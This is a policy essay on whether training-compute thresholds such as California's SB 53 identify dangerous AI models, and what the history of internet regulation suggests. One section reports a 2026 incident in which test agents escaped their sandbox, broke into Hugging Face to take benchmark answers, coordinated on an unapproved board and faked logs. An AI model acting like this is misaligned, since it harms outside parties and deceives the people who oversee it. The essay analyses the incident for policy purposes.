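Adding pre-training and reinforcement learning compute together makes the total a worse guide to capability, because an operation in one does not improve a model as much as an operation in the other. Suppose two models were each trained with 10^26 operations in the same year, but one developer used 2% of them for reinforcement learning and the other used 40%. The second model would probably be much better at mathematics and programming.

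A regulator could give reinforcement learning more weight, but nobody knows how much. The right weight depends on how good the model was after pre-training. It probably also falls as developers do more reinforcement learning, since Khatri and colleagues found that the gains level off. Epoch AI points out that policymakers could account for better pre-training methods by updating the threshold from time to time. A changing mix of methods is harder to handle, because moving the threshold doesn't correct the ranking of models near it.

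Other uses of compute improve a model without clearly belonging to its training run. OpenAI researchers attributed their 2025 gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly to models that grade answers. The Chinese model Kimi K2 learned partly from practice environments that other models had built, including the tasks, tools and marking schemes. Even a full count of this compute would not show how much each use contributed.

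Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder for outsiders to estimate. The model spends much of this stage writing trial answers, which depends more on the speed of a chip's memory than on the speed of its arithmetic, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains. The chips therefore perform fewer operations per hour, so an analyst who multiplied chip-hours by a utilisation typical of pre-training would overestimate the total compute.

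### Inference compute

A developer or user can also improve a finished model's results by using more compute on each task. The training total does not include this compute. The model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

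Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The method also works much less well where nobody can check answers automatically. For example, it suits finding software flaws better than planning laboratory work, where checking an answer can take weeks.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that compensates with extra computation during use (inference). These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the ratio must vary greatly between tasks. But no existing threshold covers inference, so models with the same training total can perform very differently.

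Cost limits how much users can gain from repeated attempts, since fifty attempts cost 50 times as much as one and the user pays again for every new problem. A company answering millions of routine questions can't afford that, but an attacker with one valuable target might. Safety tests that give a model only a small budget can therefore understate what a determined user could do with the model.

### Small models that learn from large ones

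In distillation, which Nvidia used for Minitron, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, but a teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, so the student gets much more information from the same text. Developers can also use the teacher to generate new training text.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's article with the DeepMind writers. Leading developers now distil models routinely because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta trained the two smaller Llama 4 models with help from the much larger Behemoth. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic text with GPT-4o took about a quarter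 as much compute as pre-training.

However, distillation mostly spreads existing abilities rather than creating new ones. Ho notes that a developer that has never trained a model with more than 10^25 operations can't use distillation to go beyond what models within that limit can do. Someone has to train a strong teacher model first, which will often be above a threshold even if its students are not. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, in which case even a frontier model's own training total would leave out some of the compute used to develop it.

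Distillation also overlaps with algorithmic efficiency. Most studies count only the student's compute, so a well-distilled model appears to have been trained by a very efficient method. Some of the studies in the table above tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress, but multiplying the two effects as if they were separate would count some of the gain twice.

### Training at many sites

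Developers can spread a training run across several places, which can make it harder to monitor but doesn't reduce the number of operations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from volunteers who pool computers over the internet without central control.

Large companies would split training across sites mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could run a 10-gigawatt training job at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it predicts that developers will build bigger single sites first. Splitting a run this way would not change much for a regulator, since one company would still own the run and keep its records.

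Training over the internet would be a bigger change, because there may be no single company to ask. The main obstacle is communication, since the machines in ordinary training exchange updates after every batch of data. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second. Newer methods let each machine work alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its results, with only a small loss of quality.

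Decentralised training becomes less efficient as the number of participants grows. A rough extrapolation by Epoch AI suggests that a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as many operations as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. The run's total training compute would then overstate the model's capability.

By December 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what the largest centralised runs used. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers this unlikely, because volunteers would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed about 2 × 10^25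 operations in 100 days at its peak, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's.

Monitoring plans that rely on large data centres therefore still cover the most heavily trained models. They will become less useful if efficiency gains make much smaller runs dangerous, because volunteers can already carry out runs of that size.

### More models above the line

Better methods make models below a fixed threshold more capable, and larger budgets push more models above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) breaks down the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. Investment in the biggest computing cluster was growing by a factor of about 3 a year, computing power per dollar by about 1.3, and the length of the run by about 1.13. Together, these multiply to about 4.4, close to the historical growth rate of 4.6 times a year. Higher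 spending therefore accounts for more of the growth than cheaper hardware does.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast. It projects the world's total AI compute, assumes that developers will use 30–40% of it to train models for release, and divides that amount among large and small models according to the pattern of 2017–2023. The table shows its median forecasts of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

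| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's own forecast was similar, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 estimate ranged from 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment and how many companies trained models near the frontier.

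The forecast for 10^25 did well at first. A list by Epoch AI, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, has 33 models at or above that level and another 22 that might be. The midpoint between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. The 33 models came from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. At the end of 2023, there had been four such models.

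The forecast for the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations looks too high so far. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that only three models were above that level, while the median forecast implied about 14. Secrecy explains part of the gap, but Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations suggests that part of the gap is real. Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would divide their growing supply of compute among models of different sizes much as before. Developers may instead have used more of it for experiments, synthetic data and running their models.

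These counts are rough. Epoch AI describes only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it gives no figure for eight of the models. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, while the later estimates put it above 10^26. For several models, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Such estimates are useful for counting models, but they can't show how well compute predicts capability, because the method is based on the assumption that the two are related.

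### Which way should the line move?

Whether it is better to raise or lower the threshold over time depends on what it is meant to hold constant. The table below starts from 10^26 operations and applies a threefold annual gain in efficiency, along with Epoch AI's growth rates for price-performance and the largest training run.

| What the threshold should track | Yearly change | After three years |
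|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of ability | Divide by 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| A fixed cost of training | Multiply by 1.3 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| A fixed distance from the largest run | Multiply by 4.6 | 9.7 × 10^27 |

After three years, the highest of these numbers is about 2,600 times the lowest. Under Ho's estimate of a tenfold annual gain, the threshold for a fixed level of ability would fall to 10^23. No single threshold can keep covering the same dangerous abilities while exempting small companies and keeping the regulator's workload steady.

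Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes how governments have to raise a threshold to keep start-ups below it, even as small models reach the abilities that originally justified it. The essay notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 added a cost test of $100 million, which would have protected smaller companies as computing got cheaper but would not have addressed the small models that had caught up.

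Heim and Koessler add reasons to change a threshold that have little to do with training technology. A government should raise the threshold if experience shows that the models above it pose little risk. It may also be able to raise it once society has learned to cope with a particular danger, and may have to lower it if more people become willing and able to misuse AI.

A threshold that moves with the frontier would at least keep a regulator's workload steady enough for a small staff to plan for. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year would have at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model to date, with no upward trend through 2028. But an ability that was dangerous at 10^26 operations remains dangerous after the frontier has moved to 10^27, and more developers can then afford it. A moving threshold therefore suits a law meant to examine whatever is new,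 but is a poor way to control an ability already known to be harmful.

These considerations underlie the current argument over a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Anthropic has recommended that threshold for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that it would burden smaller developers and is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models. Sacks is right that it would cover many more models, about three times as many at the end of 2026 by Kumar and Manning's medians. But limiting the rule to large developers would remove most of the burden on small ones, and the gap between the threshold and the leading models' compute matters less if efficiency gains mean that much smaller training runs can produce models capable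 of serious harm.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the leading developers still use the most compute, so a regularly revised threshold can still work as an initial filter. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI's article with the DeepMind writers predicts that new abilities will keep appearing among the models with the highest compute spending. The companies' budgets support this. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

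However, a company's spending covers more than training a single model. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $125 million, just over 1% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Most of the money must go to other things, such as serving customers, running experiments and training other models. Spending is therefore a more reliable guide to which companies are leading than to which models most need scrutiny.

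The reply is strongest if governments use a threshold for early warning. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with ten times the threshold compute, the government can examine that model and prepare before other developers can produce the same ability below the threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, the government would have about two years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it would have one year. At Scher's highest estimate, it would have about seven months, which is less time than most legislatures need to change a law.

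## Did California's threshold miss the models that mattered in 2026?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so that year was the first test of its threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold missed some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below it. The law also did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but that seems to be mainly because the law defines a reportable incident narrowly.

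### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI (2026), the break-in began as a safety test of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, to measure their maximum capabilities. The models worked in an isolated environment where they could install software packages but had no direct internet access.

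The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied those packages, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine connected to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and take test solutions from its main database. They also got into four accounts on other services.

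KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without outside help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI named its own models as the cause five days later.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, and that some faked parts of their own activity logs.

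OpenAI let the investigators study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The break-in would count as one only if the model was a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the event fit one of four categories.

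State officials based their answer on the law's categories of incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies. Neither statement mentions training compute.

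Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the break-in with each category. Three of the four require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, and it has three conditions:

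- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have done so, but nothing published by then showed whether they had tried to hide their actions.
- The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This was arguably true, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
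- The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because most improvements in a model's abilities add some risk and the break-in was far removed from any mass casualties.

The evidence of deception became stronger after the state gave its answer. METR published its findings, including the secret messages and the false logs, 16 days after Snow spoke. The third condition is still open to argument. Under SB 53, a model that evades human control is a source of catastrophic risk, and hundreds of agents had just evaded their developer's control. In December, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan still called it "unclear" whether the attack had been reportable (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

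This uncertainty is itself a defect, because under the fourth category a developer must decide whether an event was deceptive and whether it reveals a greater risk of catastrophe before it knows whether it has to report the event. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to provide the information needed to answer such questions. They add that even a mandatory report would need little more than the date and a short summary.

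Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the models also fell short of the compute threshold, because OpenAI's account of the incident doesn't state how much compute it used to train either model. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4.5 above 10^26, but OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol could be on either side of the threshold.

Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. Mission Local interprets her remark as referring to the thresholds for reporting an incident. If she meant training compute, her remark conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates that three models released before the law passed were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

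The table shows why the two possible reasons need to be kept apart.

| | SB 53's definition of an incident | A definition that includes any serious loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The models used more than 10^26 operations | Not reportable, according to the state | Reportable |
| The models used less than 10^26 operations | Not reportable | Reportable only with a lower compute threshold |

To cover these models, California would have needed a wider definition. It would also have needed a lower compute threshold, but only if the models were below 10^26.

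State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Both used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so if he is right, the difference lay in SB 1047's other provisions, such as yearly third-party audits, which SB 53 does not require.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did, and those didn't trigger SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state had other legal tools. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. But the public learned of the attack only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

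### Frontier models below 10^26

The disclosure about Claude is more direct evidence against the number itself. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms.

The word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model did reach 10^26, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer that has to publish a safety framework. But the duties that come with releasing a frontier model would not apply to the others, however capable they are. Anthropic also would not have to report an accident with one of them as a critical safety incident, even if people died, because the law's categories of incident concern frontier models.

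In SB 53's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, California's legislators warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. The expert report that Governor Newsom had requested similarly warned, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's summary, that fixed thresholds may miss risky smaller models and overregulate harmless larger ones. By contrast, the Claude models came from one of the largest developers, and some of them were at the frontier.

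McCandlish's post does not give a total for each model, so it doesn't show how far off the threshold is. If the best of these models used 9 × 10^25 operations, a slightly lower threshold would have covered it, but if it used 10^25, the threshold would have had to be ten times lower.

The post also does not explain how Anthropic counted compute. Including the compute used to generate synthetic data, for example, could push a model over 10^26. Outsiders cannot check the claim, and it supports a lower threshold that Anthropic had already proposed. But that threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, so the company had no obvious reason to understate its compute.

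Another possible explanation is that developers deliberately stay below the threshold. Brookings reports that some observers worried about this when California passed SB 53. Compute totals for each model would help test this, because a cluster just under 10^26 would suggest avoidance. But the law's duties cost little compared with a frontier training run, and a developer that limited its compute to avoid them would risk falling behind its competitors. Better algorithms are the more plausible explanation, because efficiency has been improving quickly.

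### The proposal for 10^25

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026 mainly for the US federal government, proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations. Anthropic (2026) would apply it only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and let an independent evaluator review it. A government agency would reconsider the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

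The size conditions exclude most of the developers that a threshold of 10^25 alone would cover. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 12 developers with a model at or above 10^25. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicts that the full set of conditions will cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

David Sacks criticised the lower threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks argued that leading models use about 10^27 operations, so a threshold a hundred times lower would also cover developers of much less capable models. Large companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than smaller rivals, which would give them an advantage.

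The figure of 10^27 looks high. A run of that size would cost about $1.25 billion at the rental price used earlier, more than Epoch AI estimates for any run up to July 2026. Newer chips are cheaper per operation, and developers may have started larger runs since then, so Sacks could be right about the largest models. But if some models below 10^26 are advancing the frontier, a threshold near 10^27 would miss them.

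Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 will reach more companies over time. A training run of that size costs about $12.5 million at the same rental price. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and the cost is falling. But under Anthropic's proposal, a start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and a research budget of $200 million would have no duties, however much compute it used. A start-up that spent more than $1 billion a year on research would be covered even if it had no customers, which would close a gap in SB 53's revenue test. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if legislators adopted the compute threshold without the size conditions.

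Anthropic's proposal would have done less about the break-in. It would make the theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody was hurt. But its clause on deceptive models closely follows SB 53's, including the condition about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could still have argued that it had nothing to report. Anthropic published the proposal in June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew what the agents had done.

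### California's response

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report with dozens of recommendations for the legislature. Outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

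The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards instead of letting companies write their own, and that independent parties test models during training and development as well as after release. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of the recommendations that the governor's office highlighted is about the compute threshold.

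Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it would rewrite SB 53 and lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would also reduce the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as catastrophic from 50 to one.

Staff for Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan say the bill makes loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer reportable. Developers would have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, or one hour if lives were in immediate danger. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. This matters because the break-in involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The largest developers would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state.

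| | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Size condition | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion, for all duties | Frontier AI research spending above $100 million, for the strongest duties |
| A break-in that injures nobody | Reportable only if the model's deception shows increased catastrophic risk | Same condition as SB 53 | Reportable if it resembles the incidents of summer 2026 |

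Sacks's objection fits AB 1 better than it fits Anthropic's proposal, because some of AB 1's duties would apply to every developer above 10^25. A start-up that trained one such model and spent $60 million a year on research would have no duties under Anthropic's proposal but would have some under AB 1. How much this matters depends on how much work those duties require. Reporting serious accidents takes little work unless one occurs, but assessing every model before internal use could take up much of a small team's time.

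SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced at the same time, uses 10^25 for a more ambitious purpose, to slow AI development. It would apply to developers that have trained a model above 10^25 and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months. From April 2027, it would cap the share of their compute they could use for this research. They would also have to wait after finishing a model above 10^25 before using it to automate their own research. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait.

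Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but in *Analyzing SB 27* they warn that the threshold could defeat its purpose. Developers could do their research with models just under 10^25, which are exempt from the wait. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to outperform the older, larger models that developers could use after waiting several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

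This loophole is more serious the faster efficiency improves and the less compute the older model used. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, six months of progress is equivalent to about 3.2 times as much compute. A new model trained with just under 10^25 operations would then match a six-month-old model trained with about 3 × 10^25, but matching a model trained with 10^26 would take a full year of progress. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, matching that larger model would take about two years. The exemption is therefore most damaging if the best models use only a few times 10^25 operations, which McCandlish's disclosure makes more likely.

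### Was the number at fault?

For the break-in, the law's definition of an incident was a more important fault than its compute threshold. The state did not mention compute when it declined to treat the attack as reportable, and lowering the threshold alone would have changed nothing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 was meant to produce evidence about AI risks that legislators could use to make later policies. The break-in produced a great deal of such evidence, but the government did not obtain it through the law. The report concludes that California needs to ensure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

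For the Claude models, the problem was the level of the threshold, which quickly became outdated and no longer identified the models at the frontier. If efficiency improved threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would have taken about 2.7 × 10^25 by December 2026. At a tenfold annual improvement, it would have taken about 6.5 × 10^24. The proposed threshold of 10^25 lies between these two figures, so it is roughly where California's threshold would now be if it had tracked a fixed level of ability.

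A legislature that had chosen 10^25 in 2025 would have covered more of the models of 2026, but it would still have needed to revise the number within a few years. By the same calculation, the equivalent threshold in December 2028 would be about 3 × 10^24 at the slower rate and 6.5 × 10^22 at the faster one.

California had considered a more flexible version of SB 53, but legislators narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage, excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue level for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Each change made the law more predictable for companies, but together they left the state unable to respond to the events of 2026 without passing another law.

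The legislature can take up AB 1 and SB 27 when it returns in January 2027. Newsweek reports that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of the proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development if Congress enacted it as written.

SB 53's review process could help with only part of the problem. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" as the definitions that the Department of Technology must cover in its yearly recommendations. The department can therefore recommend a new compute threshold every year, but the required review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

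## What does the history of the internet suggest about when to regulate AI?

The bills before California's legislature would tighten a law that is barely a year old. People who think this is too soon and people who think it is overdue both cite the history of the internet. Their arguments assume that AI resembles the internet in the ways that matter.

### Is AI the same kind of technology?

Economists class the internet as a general-purpose technology, an idea that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg developed in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; published in a journal in 1995). In Jovanovic and Rousseau's restatement, such a technology is widely used, improves steadily and makes further inventions possible. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the internet alongside steam engines, electricity and semiconductors.

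The internet has all three features. About six billion people have access to it, according to Reed Hundt's chapter in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026), a collection from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. Connections improved from dial-up to broadband and mobile data, and other companies used them to build online shops, video streaming and smartphone apps.

AI most clearly meets the test of improvement, since the compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold a year by most estimates. It is also spreading quickly. More than a billion people use it, about a sixth of the number with internet access. User counts don't measure how much organisations depend on AI, but *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that it is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the US faster than operators can guard against the risks. Complementary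 invention is the hardest test to judge this early. Programmers have built agents and other tools around language models, but the largest gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came only after businesses reorganised around them.

The theory also gives governments a reason to support a general-purpose technology and to be wary of rules that slow it. A better chip makes new software possible, and new software makes better chips worth developing, but neither the chipmaker nor the software company is paid for the full benefit it brings the other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two deal only through ordinary sales, both will innovate "too little, too late". Rules that slow the technology would also do some harm to every industry that builds on it. Governments may still have good reason to regulate, since electricity is as much a general-purpose technology as the internet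 and they have long regulated its safety and price.

### The case for restraint

Two documents from the 1990s set the direction of American internet policy. Section 230, which Congress passed as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. In it, Congress found that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". In the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), the White House declared that the private sector must continue to lead, and that where government had to be involved, it should provide a simple and predictable legal environment.

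Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, calls this approach "a playbook that works". In *Will AI's Future be American?* (2025), he credits it with decades of American technological dominance and a rapid rise in living standards. He warns that a patchwork of state laws would favour large companies and could help China win the race to lead in AI. His SANDBOX Act would let AI companies request two-year waivers from federal rules that obstruct them, provided they still managed the risks. At a summit reported in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he also predicted that AI would be even more transformative than the internet.

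Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a similar case. "The best thing about the Telecom Act was what it did not do," he writes. Congress aimed most of the act's rules at older industries such as telephones and cable television, which left online companies free to experiment.

Jamison, an economist who edited the collection, argues more broadly that regulators cannot know in advance which services people will want, and that companies find out by competing. In this view, rules built on fixed categories also fail when technology erases the categories. After 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote detailed rules for sharing telephone networks. According to Thierer, three of its main orders came to 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes. The system still separated local from long-distance calls, a distinction that mobile phones and broadband soon made meaningless.

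Jamison expects AI rules that depend on the type of model, its use or its industry to fail in the same way. The argument also applies to compute thresholds. California's experience supports it, because within a year of the state's law taking effect, several frontier models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But this is an argument against rigid rules, and early rules can be flexible.

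### Did light rules cause the success?

American companies came to dominate the internet under light rules, but that doesn't show the rules were the reason. The government had already done a great deal to create the industry. The Department of Defense built the early internet, and even the 1997 framework acknowledged that public money had helped finance it.

The telephone network that carried the early internet was also heavily regulated. Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, explains that the commission let people reach the internet over local telephone lines without paying the regional monopolies extra. Up to 5,000 companies began offering dial-up access, and by December 1996 America Online was selling unlimited use for $19.95 a month. Hundt believes the telephone companies would otherwise have raised the price or slowed the internet's spread, because email competed with their calls.

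Public spending also continued. The E-Rate programme, paid for partly by a charge on telephone bills, connected schools and libraries. Hundt puts state and federal spending on these connections at about $200 billion over three decades, and reports that more than 90% of classrooms were online within a few years. The FCC also let anyone use certain radio frequencies without a licence, which made Wi-Fi possible.

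Hundt is judging his own record, and Thierer and Jamison regard the network-sharing rules as a costly failure. They are partly right, because the long-distance companies never became serious competitors in local calls. But that doesn't show dial-up companies would have thrived if the telephone monopolies had been free to charge them. Regulators applied light rules to online services but stricter ones to the companies that owned the wires.

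Copying that policy faithfully might therefore involve some regulation of AI companies. Many start-ups depend on a few large firms for chips, cloud services and models. If those firms are comparable to the telephone monopolies, the 1990s offer a precedent for rules that guarantee others fair access. Such rules would protect competition but do little about dangerous models.

Other countries' experience also weakens the causal claim. In 2000, the European Union gave websites more limited protection from liability for what users posted, but Europe produced few internet giants. China's government controlled the internet much more tightly and kept out many foreign rivals, and large internet companies grew up there anyway. Light regulation was apparently neither enough nor necessary to produce such companies. The United States had other advantages, including a strong computer industry and plenty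 of venture capital. In the same collection, the economist John Mayo says the effects of the 1996 act are hard to assess because technology was changing so rapidly at the time.

Thierer cites an industry association's estimate that repealing Section 230 would cost investors at least $2.2 trillion. That estimate covers the effect of removing the protection now from companies that have built their businesses on it. It doesn't show how large the industry would have grown under a narrower law, or whether investors' gains exceeded other people's losses.

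Cruz's proposals also differ from the 1990s internet policy they are meant to copy. He proposes a regulatory sandbox for AI, but the internet of the 1990s had none, as the privacy association IAPP points out in *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. Cruz also argues that AI needs few new rules because people can already sue under existing law. But Section 230 shielded internet companies from many such lawsuits. It may not protect AI companies in the same way, because a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model rather than from another user.

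Some regulation can help an industry grow. Lawfare gives the example of the CHIPS Act, a complex law that subsidises American chip factories. It also suggests that direct limits on AI companies could increase public trust and so encourage people to use their products.

### The internet as a warning

Hundt supports much of what the government did in the 1990s but considers Section 230 a serious mistake. It let social media companies promote scams and cruelty to a huge audience, including children, with little fear of lawsuits, while newspapers and broadcasters had to take responsibility for what they published. Hundt thinks Congress should have repealed the protection or, better, let the FCC restrict how the companies used algorithms. Hundt also regrets that regulators failed to anticipate how concentrated the industry would become, and cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 84% of American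 adults used YouTube and 71% used Facebook.

Some Republicans share part of this regret. At a Senate hearing on AI, Senator Jerry Moran lamented that Congress had never passed comprehensive privacy protections, IAPP reports. Cruz has also passed and proposed laws to protect children online, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. This suggests that light rules alone did not protect children well enough.

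But Congress tried early on to protect children. The 1996 act banned indecent material online, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban a year later. The act also led to the V-chip, which let parents block violent television programmes, but few households used it. A 1998 law limited the data that websites could collect from children under 13. Legislators worried mainly about pornography, violence and data collection. Facebook did not yet exist, so they could hardly have written good rules for social media feeds.

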